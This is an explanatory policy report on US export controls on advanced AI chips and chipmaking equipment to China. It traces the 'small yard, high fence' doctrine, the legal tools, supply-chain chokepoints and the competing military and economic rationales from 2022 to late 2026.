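# Restricting advanced chips while keeping trade open: the reasons for semiconductor export controls and the groups behind them

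## How chip export controls work and where "small yard, high fence" came from

Semiconductor export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before selling certain computer chips, or the machines and software for making them, to certain countries and customers. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the means of producing them, out of China. Over the same period, US officials have said they want ordinary trade with China to continue. They call this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict restrictions on a few technologies while leaving the rest of trade alone.

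Supporters of the controls have different goals. Some want to deny China's armed forces particular weapons. Others want a lasting American lead in computing as a whole, fear what anyone might do with very powerful AI, or object to the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Chip companies and their allies in Washington argue that selling China somewhat weaker chips would serve the United States better than a ban. All of these groups are arguing over the same few legal tools and the same supply chain.

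### Why a chip is hard to classify

The State Department runs the US export regime for weapons. Chips fall under a separate regime because they are dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. As US Secretary of Defense, Gates (2010) pointed out in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* that electronic components in many third-generation mobile phones were also important parts of radars that can detect stealth aircraft. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in 2019 that facial recognition can help to aim a drone strike or to identify a customer in a shop.

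AI accelerators, the chips at the centre of the US controls, are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. An accelerator is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. A chatbot consists of billions of numbers arranged in large grids, and the computer multiplies grids together to produce each word. To simulate a nuclear warhead, engineers divide it into millions of small cells and calculate the pressure, temperature and motion in each cell at every tiny time step. Both jobs consist largely of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, so hardware that speeds up one also speeds up the other.

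Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulates American nuclear warheads on El Capitan, a supercomputer built with MI300A chips from the US company AMD. AMD sells a closely related chip, the MI300X, to cloud companies that use it to run chatbots.

Physical simulation usually needs 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors accumulate over many steps, while neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, does about thirty times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. A designer could therefore build a chip that is poor at simulating warheads but excellent at AI. That chip would still be dual-use, because armed forces also want AI for tasks such as identifying targets and steering drones. A customs officer can identify the chip in a shipment but can't tell from it what the chip will be used for.

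### Restriction by item, by buyer and by use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on dual-use exports. It can restrict a sale because of the item, the buyer, or the buyer's intended use.

Restriction by item starts from a list of controlled goods, each with a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. An exporter needs government permission, called an export licence, to ship one to a controlled destination, and the chance of approval depends on where the chip is going. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the October 2023 rules set a presumption of approval for shipments to a Kazakh company in Kazakhstan but a presumption of denial for shipments of the same chip to China, which means that BIS normally refuses the application.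 Since January 2026, BIS has instead reviewed applications to ship some chips below the top grade to China case by case.

BIS restricts exports by buyer through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive specified US items without a licence. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese entities for their work on AI and chips, including Biren, a Shanghai designer of accelerators. The new rules also stopped foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, from supplying the listed firms without a licence anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Biren could still design chips in Shanghai, but a foundry in Taiwan would need a licence to make them.

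Because the restrictions apply to named companies, a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, it suspended the change for a year, according to *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (Edelman, 2025).

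Restrictions by use can require a licence even when neither the item nor the buyer would. The newest example is a rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 on remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad and no chip enters China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence, anywhere in the world, if the exporter knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a score based on a chip's speed and number precision, which US rules use to decide whether the chip is controlled. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

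The duty can also arise after delivery. For example, a data centre in Brazil might lawfully buy several thousand accelerators for local customers and then sign up a large client with a parent company in Beijing. The data centre would then need permission from BIS, even though nothing crosses a border. Exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply this information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

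Controls on use can restrict people as well as goods. The rule of 7 October 2022 limited what US persons, including American citizens and companies, may do to support advanced chipmaking in China. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) notes that the limits applied even when no product covered by US export law was involved. An American engineer who services a foreign machine in a Chinese factory can break the rule without exporting anything.

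Most advanced chips never pass through an American port, so export controls would matter much less if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. For example, if a Taiwanese factory makes an accelerator on American machines and ships it to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore, the chip has never been in the United States. Under the October 2023 version of the rule, the seller still needs an American licence because the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

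### The supply chain and its chokepoints

No country makes an advanced chip alone. The work passes through a chain of specialists, and at several steps, known as chokepoints, so few companies can do the job that they or their governments can deny everyone else access.

The first step in producing a chip is design, and American companies lead in designing AI accelerators. Nvidia is far ahead, followed by AMD, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. None of the four owns a factory that could make these chips. China also has capable designers, especially Huawei, so an American refusal to sell finished chips hurts China mainly because it is weaker at the later steps.

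An advanced chip holds tens of billions of transistors, far too many for engineers to place by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the circuit and check it before manufacture. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the business along with Siemens EDA, a German-owned company that grew out of an American firm.

A lithography machine then prints the circuit by projecting patterned light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes machines that use it, which makes this the narrowest chokepoint in the chain. ASML and Nikon, of Japan, also make the older deep ultraviolet machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A factory without extreme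 ultraviolet machines can partly match their results by exposing a layer several times with the older light, but this adds steps and produces more defective chips. Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films, etch them away and check for faults. The leading makers of these machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

The United States has lost the most ground in fabrication. Sullivan (2021) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the country had more than 35 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990, that its share had since shrunk by two-thirds, and that it could no longer make leading-edge chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, followed by Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TSMC has since started production in Arizona, but most of its advanced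 capacity is still in Taiwan.

An accelerator also needs fast memory, because its processor is idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory meets this need with stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company, make nearly all of it. Specialist firms or the foundry then assemble the processor and memory into one unit.

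Foundries and assembly firms are awkward places to apply a control because they make what customers order and may not know who will end up with it, but the November 2026 rule puts the burden on them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a factory needs a licence to hand over an advanced chip ordered by a designer without approved or authorised status. The paper adds that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

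The chain ends in a data centre, where an operator links thousands of accelerators so that they work as one machine. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest operators, but this step is not a chokepoint in the way that lithography is, because anyone with money, land, electricity and chips can build a data centre. Companies have done so across South-East Asia and the Gulf. BIS is therefore concerned with remote access and with diversion, the resale of chips from a permitted country to a forbidden one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS cited that risk when it added licence requirements in November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for buyers that have American parent companies.

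American firms design the accelerators and make most of the design software and much of the equipment. The Netherlands supplies the critical lithography machines, Taiwan has the factories, and South Korea makes most of the memory. Washington can block sales of what American firms make. To stop sales by a Taiwanese factory or a Korean memory maker, it needs either the agreement of their governments or the foreign direct product rule, which can reach these companies because practically every advanced factory uses some American machines and software.

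### Where the phrase came from

*Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the "yard" as a place for sensitive technologies and the "high fence" as the trade and investment controls around it. The yard should hold only a narrow set of advanced technologies with military applications.

Who coined the phrase is less clear, and several published attributions are wrong or incomplete. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), a study of patent data, names Sacks as the original proposer, citing a 2019 work of hers. But in written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 8 May 2019, Sacks recommended a "small yard, high fence" approach and said she was borrowing the phrase from Gates. She cited an October 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article that she had written with Lorand Laskai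 of the Council on Foreign Relations. The text of that article in Majalla, *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, also credits Gates with the phrase but gives no date or occasion.

Gates argued for the policy in a speech on 20 April 2010, calling for a system in which "higher walls are placed around fewer, more critical items". The phrase "small yard, high fence" does not appear in that speech or in the questions that followed. He may have used it elsewhere, but no one has produced an example. Laskai and Sacks were using it in the debate over China by 2018.

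Gates thought the control list had grown too long. As a senior CIA official in 1982, he tracked forbidden transfers of American technology and found that the government was spending its effort on goods "you could buy at Radio Shack". By 2010 officials were reviewing tens of thousands of applications a year for exports to the European Union and NATO countries and approving well over 95 per cent of them. A British military transport plane had sat disabled for hours in Australia because the Australians needed American permission to fit a spare part.

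Gates proposed one control list, one licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. Items would move to lighter controls as they became less sensitive. The strictest controls would cover the "crown jewels", above all technologies that no foreign company or government could duplicate. His prepared remarks named terrorists and rogue states as the danger and did not mention China. Abramson's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* reported at the time that part of the plan needed legislation. Congress never created the single licensing agency.

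Laskai and Sacks applied the idea to a different debate. In 2018 the Trump administration was considering ways to separate the American and Chinese technology sectors, and they thought a broad separation would make the United States lose talent, research and the Chinese revenue that its chip companies used to fund new products. They advised choosing only a few technologies and guarding those aggressively. Sacks's testimony added three tests for choosing them. A technology deserves tighter control if it is essential to military technology, not merely usable by the military; if few experts outside the United States or like-minded countries understand it; and if the United States is ahead, with development confined to countries that enforce similar controls. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine easily passes the second and third tests. An AI accelerator fits the first poorly because commercial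 customers funded its development and armed forces are a small part of its market.

The Biden administration adopted the phrase in its second year. Sullivan had discussed export controls in his 2021 speech without using it. On 12 October 2022, five days after BIS issued the first chip rule, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that think tanks and universities had been citing the concept for years and that the administration was now implementing it. Kaush Arha, writing for the Atlantic Council, dates the slogan's launch to Sullivan's speech at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, but Sullivan had already used it six months earlier. Gates had wanted to shorten a list of controls, and Laskai and Sacks had wanted to prevent a rush of new ones, but Sullivan used their language to introduce the broadest new technology controls on China in decades.

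### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer components and advanced chipmaking equipment.
- 23 July 2023: Japan begins to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.
- 1 September 2023: the Netherlands begins to require licences for some deep ultraviolet lithography machines.
- 17 October 2023: BIS widens its controls on chips and equipment and adds 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List.
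- 2 December 2024: BIS announces another round of controls, which covers high-bandwidth memory.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips.
- April 2025: the US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to fall below the earlier limits.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
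- July 2025: Nvidia says that the government has promised to license H20 sales.
- 30 September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates at least half-owned by listed companies.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends that extension until 9 November 2026.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.
- 13 January 2026: BIS moves licence applications for chips of the H200's class to case-by-case review.
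- 16 November 2026: BIS releases its rule on remote access to advanced chips, adds licence requirements for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

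## The military case for restricting a few chips and leaving other trade open

The Biden administration made the military case for the chip controls in two speeches in April 2023, six months after issuing the first rule. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen spoke at Johns Hopkins University on 20 April, and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan spoke at the Brookings Institution a week later. Both argued that the United States should deny China's armed forces a few technologies that could help them fight a war, but keep trading with China in almost everything else.

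Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, said that the controls would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance". He rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade", saying that they applied to a few countries that meant to challenge the United States militarily and that US-China trade had set a record the year before.

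In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, Yellen said that the administration did not design its security measures to win a competitive advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization", and that a full separation of the two economies would be disastrous for both. She said the measures would be narrow, easy to understand and enforce, and coordinated with allies where possible. She accepted that they might have economic effects, but said the administration would not compromise on security even when this hurt American economic interests.

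Yellen was describing a purpose, so harm to Chinese companies does not refute her. But Sullivan had described a wider purpose in September 2022, when he said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using them for the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and cited an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within ten years. BIS also gave the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a reason, a human rights argument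 that does not depend on the military one.

The rule covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips, because refusing to sell China a chip achieves little if China can make an equivalent. BIS wrote that China's ability to produce these chips itself would be contrary to American interests. That position goes further than Yellen's speech, since it treats an industrial capability as a threat before anyone knows what China will make with it.

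BIS left some business open even in this area. It would normally refuse licences for chip factories in China owned by Chinese companies, but would judge applications case by case for factories owned by companies headquartered in the United States or a friendly country. A temporary licence also let companies continue some manufacturing in China if the products were for use elsewhere.

### Why a profitable sale can still do harm

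Countries trade because both sides gain. Suppose a Chinese university buys a hundred accelerators from Nvidia. The university values the computing power more than the money, and Nvidia values the money more than the chips. Now suppose the university also does research for the Chinese navy, and the chips help it design a better missile. American sailors would face greater danger, but neither Nvidia nor the university had any reason to consider that danger when they agreed on a price. Economists call an effect on people outside a deal an externality, and they call a military effect of this kind a security externality.

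Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, argued that security externalities are the most important feature of free trade agreements between states. Trade makes both economies more efficient, and a more efficient economy can pay for stronger armed forces. A government welcomes that strength in an ally and fears it in a rival, so Gowa and Mansfield concluded that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them. But Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, noted that earlier studies had found inconsistent evidence on whether alliances increase trade between their members.

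This argument applies to soya beans as well as chips, because any profitable trade makes a rival richer. On its own, it could justify restricting all trade with China, much as Western governments restricted trade with the Soviet Union. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, Sullivan (2024) said it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War model of almost no trade between rivals. Supporters of the "small yard" must therefore also argue that the harm to security varies greatly from one good to another, and that for most goods it is smaller than what Americans gain from the trade.

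Even governments at war have restricted some goods while continuing to trade in others. According to *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade*, a study of trade between enemies, Britain traded with its First World War opponents until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice. It began the war by restricting exports of only 20 per cent of the goods it eventually banned. *Trade in War* adds that Britain allowed coal to reach the enemy for the first year, although its own navy still depended on coal. The example only partly supports the case for a short list of restricted goods, because Britain's list grew fivefold in four years.

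Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a method for picking out the goods that need a government's attention. They multiply three quantities:

- how much the good matters to the economy or the armed forces
- how much of its benefit or risk companies and individual military services ignore when they act alone
- how far that benefit or risk falls on one country and not equally on its rivals.

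Ding and Dafoe multiply the quantities, so a good that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but they do not count it as strategic because most countries can easily build or buy one. Nitrates were strategic in the First World War because explosives needed them and Chile was the world's main supplier. Britain's naval blockade cut Germany off from Chile and badly reduced its supply of explosives. Ding and Dafoe put computer chips since 1980 in the same class as nitrates, as goods with few substitutes and a supply that someone could plausibly cut off.

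### Three tests and three products

By this argument, an export control is worthwhile if the good has high military value, the buyer has few substitutes, and the lost trade costs the seller's country little. In *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Alekseev and Lin (2025) turned a version of these tests into a formula for the tax a government should put on exports to a country it might have to fight, treating a ban as a very high tax.

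Their example is American chip exports to China. Of each dollar of exports, roughly 20 cents goes to the Chinese military, and roughly 10 cents returns to the United States inside electronics, which a tax would make more expensive for Americans. If we leave out the usual effects of a tax on world prices, the best tax is roughly proportional to:

(w × M − D) ÷ e

M is the military share, here 0.20, and D is the share that comes back, here 0.10. w is how much the government values winning a possible war compared with civilian consumption, and e is how easily Chinese buyers can switch to other chips. Using invented values for w and e, if w is 1 and e is 2, the result is 0.05. If tension with China raises w to 3, the result rises to 0.25. If China then develops good chips of its own and e rises to 10, the result falls back to 0.05. If a government can only ban a good or allow it, a ban becomes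 the better choice once the ideal tax is high enough.

Alekseev and Lin also checked whether governments follow this logic in practice. They used American defence purchasing data to score goods for military use, adjusted the scores for how easily buyers could find substitutes, and compared them with official dual-use lists. The adjusted score accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in which goods were listed, compared with 35 per cent for the military's share of sales alone. Officials' choices therefore reflect substitutability as well as military demand, although this does not show that they chose well. The model also leaves out time, and therefore any research that companies would have funded with the lost sales.

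Leading AI accelerators are not essential to military systems in the way that Sacks's first test required, so the case for controlling them depends on how much the armed forces gain from the chips they get. In *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Project Maven, the US Defense Department's effort to speed up its use of AI. The project's staff found that the department's ordinary computers were unsuitable for modern AI, and spent a significant share of a budget that eventually exceeded 250 million dollars a year on specialised computing.

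Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified American products. The *Wall Street Journal* later found that China's top nuclear weapons research institute had repeatedly bought American graphics processors. This evidence covers only public contracts, but it shows that Chinese military buyers wanted American chips and had few good alternatives.

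Substitutes were scarce in 2022 because of Chinese companies' weakness in manufacturing. Allen estimated that the Chinese designers Biren and Cambricon were perhaps only a year behind Nvidia in design quality. A ban on Nvidia's chips alone would have given them a market, so the ban could work only together with limits on who could make their chips.

The case for restricting accelerators is weakest on the cost of lost trade, because most buyers are civilian and a national ban blocks many harmless sales for each dangerous one. The ban may also fail to stop the dangerous sales. Cutting China's supply of accelerators by nine-tenths could still leave enough for a single weapons laboratory, and China built its first nuclear weapons in the 1960s without them. The military case is therefore stronger for uses that need very large numbers of chips, such as training the most capable AI models or running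 AI across all the armed forces, than for the nuclear simulations that BIS emphasised in 2022.

Older deep ultraviolet lithography machines of the simpler "dry" type, which suit circuits with features of about 65 nanometres or larger, have some military value because missiles and radios contain many chips of this kind. But ASML and Nikon both make such machines, and there is a second-hand market. In 2023, Allen put Chinese equipment makers more than 15 years behind the American state of the art, though they may still be able to make older designs. Restricting these machines would also block a lot of trade, because Chinese factories use them to make chips for cars and household appliances sold worldwide.

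A more advanced "immersion" machine is harder to classify. It puts water between the lens and the silicon wafer to print finer lines, and a factory can use it for ordinary chips or, with repeated exposures, for advanced ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this kind of problem by basing its controls on what a factory made. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), an exporter needed a licence to send controlled items to a Chinese factory that made chips beyond set limits, such as processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer. The United States could therefore refuse a tool to one factory and let a company sell the same tool to another. This works only if officials know what each factory is making, and a factory can change its products after delivery.

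A typical car chip is a small processor that controls the windows or checks the tyre pressure. Armed forces use such chips in trucks, drones and missiles. Alekseev and Lin cite press reports of Western components in the Russian missile that hit a children's hospital in Kyiv. But several companies in Europe, Japan, the United States and China sell similar chips, so a Chinese arms maker that lost one supplier could turn to another. Restrictions would also make carmakers everywhere pay more or wait longer. Car chips are therefore left unrestricted, for the same reason that Ding and Dafoe leave out the machine gun.

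Which chips are worth restricting depends on who is buying and when. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted the sale of many ordinary chips to Russia, even though Russia could obtain substitutes. With a war under way, they were willing to give up trade for even a small military effect, which corresponds to a higher w in the formula. The "small yard" therefore has no fixed size, even in theory, and a worsening relationship with China would justify a larger one.

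### Why openness is part of the argument

Supporters of the military case see continued trade as a benefit to keep where possible, and they also think the controls would work less well without it, because the United States depends on others to make them effective.

The most important of these are allied governments. According to Allen, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands accounted for nearly 90 per cent of world sales of chipmaking equipment in 2023, so the United States could not cut off China's supply alone. Allied ministers have to explain to local companies why they should lose Chinese customers, which is much harder if American companies seem to benefit. Brookings' *Distinguishing US economic policy from China's is important*, a commentary on the two April speeches, warned that other governments might see the policy as "self-interest wrapped up in national security garb". Yellen's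 denial of an economic motive therefore mattered outside China too.

Alekseev and Lin simulated trade policy in a possible conflict between the United States and China to estimate how much allies add to its effect. China's export restrictions had a greater effect than American ones when the United States acted alone, but American restrictions became much more powerful when the whole Western coalition joined. Shipments through third countries cut the effect of trade policy in half. The simulation also gives a reason to doubt that export controls should be the main tool, since government support for domestic industry had five times the effect of trade policy because countries produce most of their military equipment at home.

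Chip companies use today's sales to pay for research on future chips. Ding and Dafoe point out that export restrictions often slow innovation in the country that imposes them. If the United States banned all chip sales to China, American companies would lose revenue that helps them stay ahead, and the lead that the controls depend on would shrink. Restricting only the most advanced chips lets these companies keep earning revenue from less advanced products.

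Allen adds that selling chips below the line keeps Chinese makers of those chips facing foreign competition, which makes it harder for them to grow. He describes the controls as a way to defeat both parts of China's plan to buy American chips for now and develop Chinese replacements as soon as possible. This may be good strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with Yellen's assurance that the United States was not trying to hold back China's technological modernisation, because a policy that aims to stop China from replacing American chips does hold back part of it.

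A narrow control is also easier to defend legally. International trade rules allow exceptions for national security, and a government can invoke them more convincingly for chips that help design missiles than for a ban that mostly protects its own manufacturers. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, Congress declared that the United States should use export controls only to the extent necessary for security and foreign policy, and only after fully considering their effect on the American economy.

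Finally, a country that keeps most of its trade has more to lose by retaliating. After leaving office, Sullivan told Schneider in *Jake Sullivan*, an interview for the podcast ChinaTalk, that the administration had considered the risk of retaliation before it issued the 2022 rule. He said it had kept the controls narrow to avoid the kind of reaction that followed President Trump's 145 per cent tariffs in 2025. China still restricted exports of some minerals during the Biden years, so narrow controls did not prevent retaliation altogether. Sullivan was defending his own policy, and he conceded that it was "hard to say for sure" that the judgment was right. A technology expert he respected had told him that the controls should be broad and include older chips.

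### A chip with no military version

Critics of this reasoning say that governments cannot restrict an accelerator's military uses without restricting all the others. For some older technologies, a government could separate the military product from the civilian one, as with chips hardened against radiation for use in missiles and satellites. Accelerators have no separate military version, so a weapons laboratory and a hospital can buy the same model, and a country-wide ban stops both. The list of banned products may be short, but the ban affects every use of them, including medical research, weather forecasting and online translation.

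*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, cites several critics who make this complaint about the October 2022 rule. One analyst expected the costs to be "well out of proportion to Washington's cited military and intelligence concerns" and thought the real aim was to stop China from becoming an advanced economic equal.

The administration replied by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese government policy that aims to remove the barriers separating civilian research and business from the armed forces and arms industry. Under this policy, a university laboratory may work for a missile maker, and a commercial company may pass its technology to the army. For decades before 2022, American officials had approved dual-use exports to China for civilian customers and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its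 armed forces. BIS concluded that military-civil fusion had weakened the existing rules by making it harder to tell these two kinds of exports apart.

The US government acted on that conclusion in its October 2022 rule, which required American citizens and companies to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China even when they could not determine what the chips were for. Earlier limits had generally applied only if they knew that their work was contributing to a banned use. Allen adds a practical reason for the change, which is that resellers inside China had still been able to get chips to the armed forces even though American companies reliably obeyed the earlier ban on sales to known military users.

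Kot describes the problem more generally in terms of "dual-use distinguishability", meaning how easily one state can tell another's civilian use of a technology from its military use. He argues that this depends partly on the country that has the technology, whereas most earlier writers had focused on the technology itself. Civilian purchases look less safe when the government can pressure private companies, or when the arms industry shares suppliers and engineers with ordinary business. As officials in Washington came to see China in this way, they moved from restricting particular users to restricting the whole country.

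If Kot is right, the same chip could be safe to sell to one country and dangerous to sell to another, and a country-wide control is reasonable where users are hard to tell apart. But his thesis explains why American officials became more suspicious without showing that their suspicions were accurate. He relies on a single case and warns against drawing too sharp a contrast between a free-market United States and a state-run China. Project Maven supports that warning, since Nvidia invited the general who led it to give a keynote at its 2017 conference, and American forces also buy AI hardware from civilian companies.

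Kot also connects the problem to the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe. Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether the United States is restricting chips to keep them from the Chinese army or to slow the Chinese economy, because the rule looks the same either way. A strong reaction from Beijing would then seem to confirm American fears. Yellen's promise to explain American measures and listen to concerns was meant to reduce this danger, but the explanations help only if Chinese officials believe them.

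Military-civil fusion also doesn't explain why controls should cover only a few technologies. If China's armed forces can obtain whatever Chinese civilians buy, the United States cannot trust a civilian label on car chips, older machines or laboratory supplies any more than on accelerators. The reasons for limiting the controls have to come from the other two tests, whether China has substitutes and how much the lost trade would cost.

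Since January 2026, BIS has also partly returned to distinguishing between users. It now reviews applications to sell China chips of the H200's class case by case, which makes sense only if officials can judge which Chinese buyers are safe. BIS said in 2022 that this was becoming harder.

In his 2024 speech, Sullivan listed four questions that the Biden administration asked before imposing a control: whether the technology was fundamental to national security, where the United States was ahead or dangerously dependent, whether rivals had immediate substitutes, and how broad a coalition would support the control. The list did not include how much the lost trade would cost.

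## The case for holding the widest possible technology lead over China

Jake Sullivan gave a much broader reason for the chip controls seven months before he tied them to the military balance. He spoke on 16 September 2022 to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group on technology and national power chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Sullivan said that the United States had followed a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He said that this approach no longer suited the times, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

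The difference between the two policies grows every year. If the best American chip doubles in speed with each generation, a sliding scale of two generations always lets a Chinese buyer get a chip a quarter as fast as the best one, because the limit rises whenever the best chip improves. Under a frozen limit, the buyer's chip falls to a sixteenth of the best chip's speed after two more generations and to a sixty-fourth after four. This gap widens without any new rule, as long as China cannot make better chips itself.

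BIS chose fixed limits three weeks after the speech. In his critique of the controls, *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that BIS set the threshold for advanced logic factories at 14 and 16 nanometres, when the leading companies were already making chips at 7 and 5.

Sullivan wanted the United States to concentrate on a few fields because he expected about 80 per cent of its success to depend on a fifth of technologies. He thought computing, biotechnology and clean energy mattered most, and called them "force multipliers" because progress in them speeds up work in many others. Most of his plan concerned what Americans should do at home and with allies, such as paying for research and attracting foreign scientists. But he also pointed to the restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers in military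 equipment. He concluded that export controls could burden an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, as well as keep technology away from it.

### Whether the two speeches agree

The standards Sullivan set in September 2022 and April 2023 can give different answers about the same sale. The September standard was to keep as large a lead as possible, while the April test was whether a technology could tilt the military balance. Suppose a Chinese drug company wants accelerators to search for new medicines. In the White House text, Sullivan described advances in computing as new sources of economic growth, so a stronger Chinese drug industry would reduce the American lead. But new medicines rarely tilt the military balance. The April standard also gives officials a reason to stop once further restrictions no longer affect what an army can do, whereas the September standard sets no limit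 because a lead can always be larger.

Several people noticed the difference. Brookings asked commentators to respond to the April speech, and Bob Davis, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, quoted the September line in his response and called part of the policy an effort to "hobble China". Josh Gotbaum, a former assistant secretary of defense, thought the yard was not small, because companies will use AI in electric cars, aircraft and many other products. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics noted that many of the areas where Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead were crucial to commercial technology.

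Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official who was by then a lawyer for many of the affected companies, offered a reading that makes the two speeches consistent. In an interview published in October 2022, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), he explained that since the 1990s the United States and its allies had mostly controlled items with an identifiable link to a weapon, such as a chip hardened against radiation. The new rule controlled technology several steps removed from any weapon. Modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which in turn need particular machines, software and engineers. Nobody can say which accelerator will help to design which missile, so officials try to hold back the whole base of computing.

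On this reading, the United States seeks a large lead for the sake of military advantage. Wolf saw nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic aim. He said that its drafters had clearly tried not to disturb supply chains for older chips, and that it was "not a broad decoupling agenda". Sullivan gave this reading some official support in 2024, when he said that the United States was controlling only the most sensitive technologies, those that would define "national security and strategic competition".

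This reading fits the October rule better than the September speech. Wolf took the speech to be about a competitive economy as well as a modern army, and Sullivan had called keeping an edge in science both a domestic and a national security issue. Two months after Sullivan's speech, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave a speech at MIT, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo on the U.S. Competitiveness*. Ambrose (2022), in *Raimondo Spells Out Biden's Strategy for Competing with China*, described her as reiterating Sullivan's remarks. But Sullivan had used the phrase about certain technologies, such as advanced chips, while Raimondo applied it to all three families of technology. Clean energy may make the United States less dependent on foreign fuel, as Sullivan argued, but it is hard to see how the widest possible lead in solar panels would shift the military balance.

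### Technology as the base of national power

People who want the largest possible lead disagree about what it is for. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage* (2022) gives the most general answer, that technology pays for everything else a powerful country does. It argues at length that a rich country can raise its living standards over the long run only by adopting better technology to produce more per worker, and that the resulting growth funds research, diplomacy and armed forces. If this is right, a Chinese lead in factory robots would endanger the United States even if the robots were never used to make weapons.

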